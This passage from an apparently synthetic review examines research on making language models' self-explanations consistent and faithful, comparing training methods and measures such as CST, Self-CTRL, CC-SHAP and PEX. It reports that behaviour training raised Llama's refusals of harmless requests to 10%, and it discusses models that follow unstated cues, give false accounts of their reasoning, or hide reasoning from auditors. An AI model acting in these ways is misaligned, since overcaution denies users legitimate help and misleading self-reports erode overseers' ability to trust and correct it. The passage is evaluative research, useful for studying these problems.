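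The training may also make the model follow misleading cues more often. The one-to-two-point accuracy loss comes from questions without cues, so it wouldn't reflect this. The main experiments used a weight of 5 for reasoning that corrects the simulator's guess, which kept cue-following roughly steady in large models. A lower weight can reduce cue-following while also making the cues' influence easier to detect, so developers who care about the answers as well as the reasoning might prefer one.

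### More refusals after behaviour training

In all three Self-CTRL settings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of its original 62%. But Pres and colleagues used only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A test of this size could detect a collapse in general knowledge but could easily miss a loss of several points.

The effect on refusals is much clearer. Pres and colleagues gave the model 300 harmless requests from WildChat. Refusals rose from 1% to 10% after behaviour training, to 7% after mixed training, and to 3% after explanation training. They describe the 3% rate as unchanged.

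The starting refusal rate is evidently 1% for behaviour training and 3% for explanation training, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even from 3%, a rise to 10% would be too large to explain by chance. The true rise may also be larger, because the method for classifying refusals counts partial refusals as compliance.

They call the shift small and say that behaviour training improves safety without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests. That description is too generous, because a chatbot that refuses one harmless request in ten would annoy its users. Many developers would reject that refusal rate even in exchange for the large fall in successful attacks on HarmBench.

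The safeguards against blanket refusal didn't prevent this rise. The penalty for unnecessary refusals applied only when the model's stated rule didn't call for refusal, so a model with a vague rule could refuse needlessly without penalty. The consistency reward also used requests from a dataset designed to stress-test models, and the caution Llama learned from them may have carried over to everyday conversation.

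Pres and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU accuracy was stable, but it complied with fewer harmless requests after behaviour training and mixed training. Testing only general knowledge would not have revealed the main side effect in either model.

### Holding behaviour in place

Developers can keep a model's ordinary answers from changing during explanation training by mixing those answers into the training data. Hase and Potts do this with 80% of the counterfactual inputs when training on cues and 20% when training on model-written questions. For 1,000 questions with cues, this adds about 800 examples. The method preserves mistakes along with correct answers, so it can prevent a loss of accuracy but isn't meant to produce a gain.

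The other remedy, a KL penalty, carries more information than a sampled answer. If the original model answers "yes" 70% of the time, a single sample is only "yes" or "no", but the penalty can preserve the 70% probability.

Some answers still drift. When Guo and colleagues used Llama's explanation labels, Qwen3-8B kept both of its original answers, with and without the cue, on about 80% of questions. If changes to the two answers were independent, about one answer in ten changed. Some of those changes may have been corrections, so this figure doesn't measure lost accuracy.

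Karvonen and colleagues report less drift in an appendix on KL regularization, although they applied the penalty to only 1% of the training samples. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B diverged from the original model by 0.03 on conversations it hadn't trained on, a difference they compare to the effect of storing a model's parameters at 4-bit precision.

That is a small change. If the figure is a per-token average in natural logarithms, it is equivalent to a word's probability falling from 70% to about 58% in a choice between two words. Most tokens in a conversation are much more predictable than that, so the change would usually be hard to notice.

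The penalty also preserved Qwen's ability to reason at length before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on one-word replies damages this ability, a serious and easily missed loss in a model that people use for difficult problems. The appendix gives no benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't show that explanation training can be added to a finished model without reducing its accuracy.

### Gains and costs compared

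The consistency measures in this table use different questions, simulators and units, so a 35-point rise in G-mean on planted cues cannot be compared with a 6.6-point rise in agreement on ordinary questions. The accuracy figures also come from different tests.

| Method | Model | Consistency measure and change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-finetuning, training datasets | LLaMA-2-13B | agreement with Claude-2's predictions, +6.6 points | +2.7 points |
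| EC-finetuning, unseen datasets | LLaMA-2-13B | agreement with Claude-2's predictions, +3.3 points | +2.3 points; three of seven datasets fell |
| EC-finetuning on its own data, StrategyQA | LLaMA-2-13B | agreement with predictions, +4.4% relative | −5.4%, unclear whether points or relative |
| CST, MMLU questions with cues | gpt-oss-120b | G-mean, +35 points | usually −1 to −2 points |
| CST, ARC questions with cues | gpt-oss-120b | G-mean, +22 points | 0.0 on ARC, −0.1 points on MMLU-Pro |
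| Self-CTRL, explanation training | Llama-3.1-8B | normalized simulatability gain, −0.09 to 0.81 | within about 2 points on MMLU |
| Self-CTRL, mixed training | Llama-3.1-8B | normalized simulatability gain, −0.09 to 0.66 | within about 2 points on MMLU |
| Self-CTRL, behaviour training | Llama-3.1-8B | normalized simulatability gain, −0.09 to −0.29 | within about 2 points on MMLU |

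## Does higher consistency show that an explanation is faithful?

An explanation is consistent if it matches the model's other answers, and faithful if it describes what produced the original answer. An explanation could have either property without the other, so higher consistency after training doesn't show whether models have become better at reporting how they reach their answers.

### What a failed prediction shows

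Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help readers predict the model's answers in similar cases. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. If age decided the diagnosis, the model should give a different diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same test results. If it gives the same diagnosis at every age, the explanation was wrong.

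An explanation can be faithful even if it doesn't match the model's answers to follow-up questions, because the model may reach those answers in a different way. For example, a model could apply the rule "all birds can fly" to sparrows but recall a separate fact about penguins. If it cited the rule to explain its sparrow answer, the explanation would be accurate but would mislead a reader about the model's answer for penguins.

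Predictions can also fail because a model's output is partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' self-explanations, partly because the answer and the explanation can change from one run to the next. But randomness seems to cause only a small part of the problem. For Gemma 3 27B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 0.91. Simulators given the model's explanations reached only 0.35.

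One failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, but repeated failures on closely related questions are hard to excuse.

### What a correct prediction shows

A false explanation of how a model reached its answer can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose a model adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 with the formula n(n + 1)/2 but explains that it added them one at a time. A reader who believes this will correctly predict 5,050 and every other total, so the explanation is perfectly consistent even though it is false.

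Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption that fails here, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The mistake is harmless in arithmetic because the two methods always give the same answer. It is more serious if a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but cites their low income. Income will correctly predict the model's decisions as long as the poorer applicants live in the rejected postcodes. Only follow-up questions that change an applicant's income but not their postcode, or the reverse, can expose the false explanation.

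The simulator may also be able to predict the answer without the explanation. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the first question is whether a certain animal is a good pet, and the follow-up adds that the animal is a large wild tiger. Almost anyone would predict "no", whatever the model had said about the first question. A no-explanation control corrects for this, but the evaluation of EC-finetuning didn't have one.

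Finally, an explanation can gain precision by implying less. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) compares two explanations of a news summary. The first is that the summary should include the key event, and the second is that it should mention the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The second implies nothing about a summary of an election report, so it can't be wrong about one. Llama's rules narrowed in a similar way under Self-CTRL. The remedy is to make the simulator predict the answer to every question in a fixed set, because a narrow explanation will then add little to the simulator's accuracy.

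These remedies make the score a better measure of how much a reader can learn about the model's behaviour from an explanation, but a false account of the model's reasoning can still lead to correct predictions.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that this problem affects all the tests of faithfulness then in use. The tests change a model's input or its written reasoning and check whether the outputs are still consistent with each other, but they don't examine the computation that produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

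They compare such tests to a police interrogation. A contradiction exposes the suspect, but a consistent story may only mean that the police haven't asked the right question yet. A test of the model's internal workings would be more like a lie detector, which uses signs such as blood pressure that a suspect can't easily control.

To support the argument, Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results often disagreed. The table gives the percentage of examples that passed four of the tests on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another:

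| Test | An example passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the question | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 58 |
| Suggest an answer in the prompt | the answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1 | 100 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58 | 0 |
| Reword the start of the reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47 | 100 |

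GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gets extreme scores because it mostly ignores these changes. It passes tests that reward a stable answer and fails tests that reward a changed one, but we can learn little about its explanations from either result.

Because the tests disagree, they can't all be good measures of one property, though at least one may still measure faithfulness. The comparison didn't include any test with a simulator, but the argument applies equally to those, since a simulator sees only what the model writes.

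Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which looks at how each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It estimates each contribution by hiding different sets of words and recording how the probability of the output changes. It then scales the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1 and compares the two sets:

CC-SHAP = (c · d) / (‖c‖ × ‖d‖)

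Here c lists how much each input word contributes to the answer, and d lists how much each contributes to the explanation, averaged over the explanation's words. The formula is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and can fall to −1. Suppose three input words contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.33, because the explanation depends mainly on a word that hardly affected the answer.

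CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings, but the two authors say that it, too, measures only self-consistency. They add that nobody has established how similar the computations behind an answer and its explanation must be for the explanation to count as faithful, even with full access to a model's internals. By that standard, no current test can show that an explanation is faithful. Guo and colleagues come closer to what the two authors ask for with patching experiments, in which they changed a model's internal activations and found that its answers and explanations shifted together.

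### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Mayne and colleagues don't answer Parcalabescu and Frank directly, but their paper contains the natural reply that people use explanations mainly to learn how a model will behave in similar cases. Researchers already judge some simpler explanation methods by how well they predict that behavior. LIME, for example, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions for inputs close to the original.

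In a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Causal* faithfulness requires the written explanation to have helped produce the answer, while *explanatory* faithfulness requires only that it describe the real reasoning correctly. They prefer to measure explanatory faithfulness because they expect explanations to play less of a causal role as models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

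They also argue that the best-known alternative no longer works. That test adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions the cue's influence. Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, cues still often swayed gpt-oss-120b in Hase and Potts's experiments, so whether the test works depends on the model.

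The strength of this reply depends on what the explanation is needed for. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring model would treat two similar applicants alike needs only a correct prediction. A safety auditor may need to know what a model will do in situations that no test has covered, where a false explanation that fits every tested case could predict the wrong behavior. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. They also leave open whether results from ordinary tasks apply to a model with a reason to hide its reasoning.

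### How much do ordinary explanations help?

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from models without any special training raised simulators' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The benefit also varied by subject, with an average normalized gain of 0.43 for diagnosing diabetes but only 0.06 for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

The explanations that misled all five simulators seem to come mostly from models' trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than from attempts to hide social bias. In a task of predicting a person's income, changing the person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely (the paper gives both figures), while changing sex, race or age made no difference.

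These gains don't by themselves show that a model is reporting its own reasoning, because any sensible explanation of the answer might help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
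| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. But another model's explanation gave a simulator between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so only a small part of the gain is evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues note that models might have learned even that part as facts about themselves during training. The explanations could still be faithful, since two models that give the same answer may have reasoned alike.

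*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar result for chains of thought. It tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, and used GPT-5-mini as the simulator to predict the models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting Llama's exact answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy in predicting the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

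One example shows why reasoning helps across models. The follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer with a date. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With the reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would help predict the answer of any careful reader.

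The study also compared the models' own explanations with feature attributions. The researchers altered the passage to find which parts most affected the answer, then put those parts into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The range covers the three models:

| Explanation given to the simulator | Gain in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
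| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The sentence and word attributions came from the same measurements of the same models, but the sentence attributions helped a good deal in predicting the models' answers and the word attributions didn't help at all. A list of the most influential words may be quite accurate and still not help a reader predict the next answer. Low predictive value is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, and high predictive value doesn't fully establish that it is faithful.

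The large advantage of chain of thought over post-hoc explanations probably depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found little difference between the two on StrategyQA, as did Hong and Roth. When both questions concern the same passage, step-by-step reasoning about that passage is more likely to be relevant to the second question.

### What people learn from explanations

In Hong and Roth's study with people, the average gain was two percentage points, but the gain differed between kinds of follow-up question. Language models wrote some of the questions, as in the 2023 study. The researchers made others through *pragmatic perturbations*, controlled edits based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. One edit changes "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and another changes a car to a sports car.

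On questions from language models, people were right about 53% of the time with or without explanations. On the edited questions, their accuracy rose from 67.5% without explanations to 71.5% with them. That is only 16 more correct predictions out of 400, so it is at most weak evidence that the two kinds of question differ. Still, the choice of follow-up questions could determine whether a study finds that explanations help.

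The participants also wrote down their reasons. They predicted the model's answers well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question, and badly when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, then wrongly concluded that the model would class police officers as dangerous.

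Language models gained much more as simulators, about 30 points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the scoring. The simulators could decline to guess, and on one set of yes/no questions the weaker one scored only 40.5% without explanations. That is below chance, which suggests that the researchers counted declined questions as wrong. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making the simulator more likely to answer.

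Explanations also made these simulators less likely to predict that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. Hong and Roth treat these results as evidence that explanations are useful, but say they don't claim the explanations are faithful.

### Skills and facts

The kind of task may also affect what the test can show. Limpijankit and colleagues extended it from yes/no questions to longer texts, using news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they broke each explanation into small units and checked whether each unit appeared in the new output:

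precision = units of the explanation that appear in the new output / all units of the explanation

For medical advice, they counted only the units that recommended something. In both tasks, they used only new inputs to which the whole explanation applied. In the part of the study with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

| Task and kind of explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
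| News summary, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summary, post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical advice, chain of thought | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical advice, post-hoc | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test works better for skills than for knowledge. A summarizer can follow one procedure for almost any article, such as stating the key event and then its outcome, and an explanation can describe that procedure. Medical advice depends on many separate facts, and a small change can make a new one relevant. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard, but if the person adds that they started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might advise them to stop taking it. The first explanation could have been completely faithful without mentioning caffeine.

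The idea is plausible and fits Hase and Potts's failure to improve predictions on MMLU, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The prompts asked for abstract explanations of summaries and specific explanations of medical advice, which could by itself have produced the difference in generality. GPT-4 Turbo also broke only 57% of the medical explanations into units correctly, compared with 96% for news. The experiment also had no control without explanations. Most people would expect a news summary to include the key event, so a precision of 0.81 or 0.89 may reflect what people already know about summaries.

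### Does training on one kind of consistency improve another?

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes judging training more strictly, by training a model on one kind of consistency and testing it on others. If a model trained only to say what change would alter its answer also got better at naming the words important to that answer, it would probably have improved at explaining itself in general. If only the trained measure improved, the model may just have learned to pass that test. Two later studies come close to this design.

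Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025), trained models that detect fake reviews to write explanations that support their predictions. They noticed that GPT-4 would cite a hotel review's positive language as evidence that the review was genuine, and also as evidence that it was fake. An explanation that supports both conclusions can't be the full reason for either.

Their measure, PEX, compares the model's confidence in its answer a to a question q with and without the explanation e:

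PEX = log [p(a | q, e) / p(not a | q, e)] − log [p(a | q) / p(not a | q)]

If the explanation raises the model's confidence from 80% to 90%, PEX is log 9 − log 4, or about 0.81. If confidence falls to 60%, PEX is about −0.98. Between 62% and 86% of explanations from three models scored below zero, which the researchers count as inconsistent.

That count may exaggerate the problem. If a model gives its answer a probability of 99.9% and the explanation lowers it to 99%, PEX is about −2.3, even though the probability has barely changed. The models were trained to detect fake reviews and probably gave many answers very high probabilities, so an unfamiliar prompt containing any analysis could have lowered their scores.

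Zhao and Daumé then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one. The preferred explanations had high PEX scores and the rejected ones had low scores. Average PEX rose for all three models on both datasets, but stayed below zero in three of the six cases.

To measure faithfulness, they trained a second model, the student, to imitate the first from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. They then tested how well the student predicted the first model's answers to new questions without seeing any explanations. Compared with explanations from before the PEX training, the new ones raised the student's score by 9.7 points in the best case and by 1.5 to 5.1 points in the other five. (The score is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.)

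The gain carried over from one measure to another, which is encouraging. But the second measure also tests prediction, and it doesn't control for general knowledge of the task. The first model classified about 94% of reviews correctly, so a student could predict its answers well by learning to recognize fake reviews. Explanations with higher PEX scores may have helped the student learn that skill better without describing the first model's reasoning any more accurately.

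In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a measure closer to its workings. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they compared the input words that affected an answer with those that affected its explanation. The model wrote five explanations for each question. The researchers ordered the input words by their effect on the answer and by their effect on each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how closely the two orders agreed. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the highest-ranked explanation over the lowest.

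Training on comparisons between good and bad explanations raised the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.182 to 0.206 on one set of common-sense questions, with importance measured by LIME. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations lowered it to 0.107, so the method needed the bad explanations too. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.5%. The method had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where the score for the worst explanations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

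The consistency gains carried over to datasets outside the training data, but some of them came from changes in how the model answered. On one unseen dataset, the trained Llama's explanations agreed better with its own answers (about 0.216, up from 0.195 before training) but slightly worse with the original model's answers (0.183 to 0.188).

The gains mostly didn't carry over to other ways of measuring importance. Models trained with LIME improved when evaluated with LIME, but not when evaluated with a gradient-based method, and the reverse was also true. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. The agreement between the two methods' rankings looks no better than chance, though they describe it as moderate. The methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%, which is what random choices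 among five would give on average.

Admoni and colleagues reply that the model can't simply have exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they hadn't trained on it. But both scores use the same estimates of importance, so an error in those estimates could raise both. If the explanations had come to depend on whatever drove the answers, a second sound method should have shown at least part of the improvement. Either the model learned something specific to each method, or at least one of the methods is too unreliable to show whether the explanations became more faithful.
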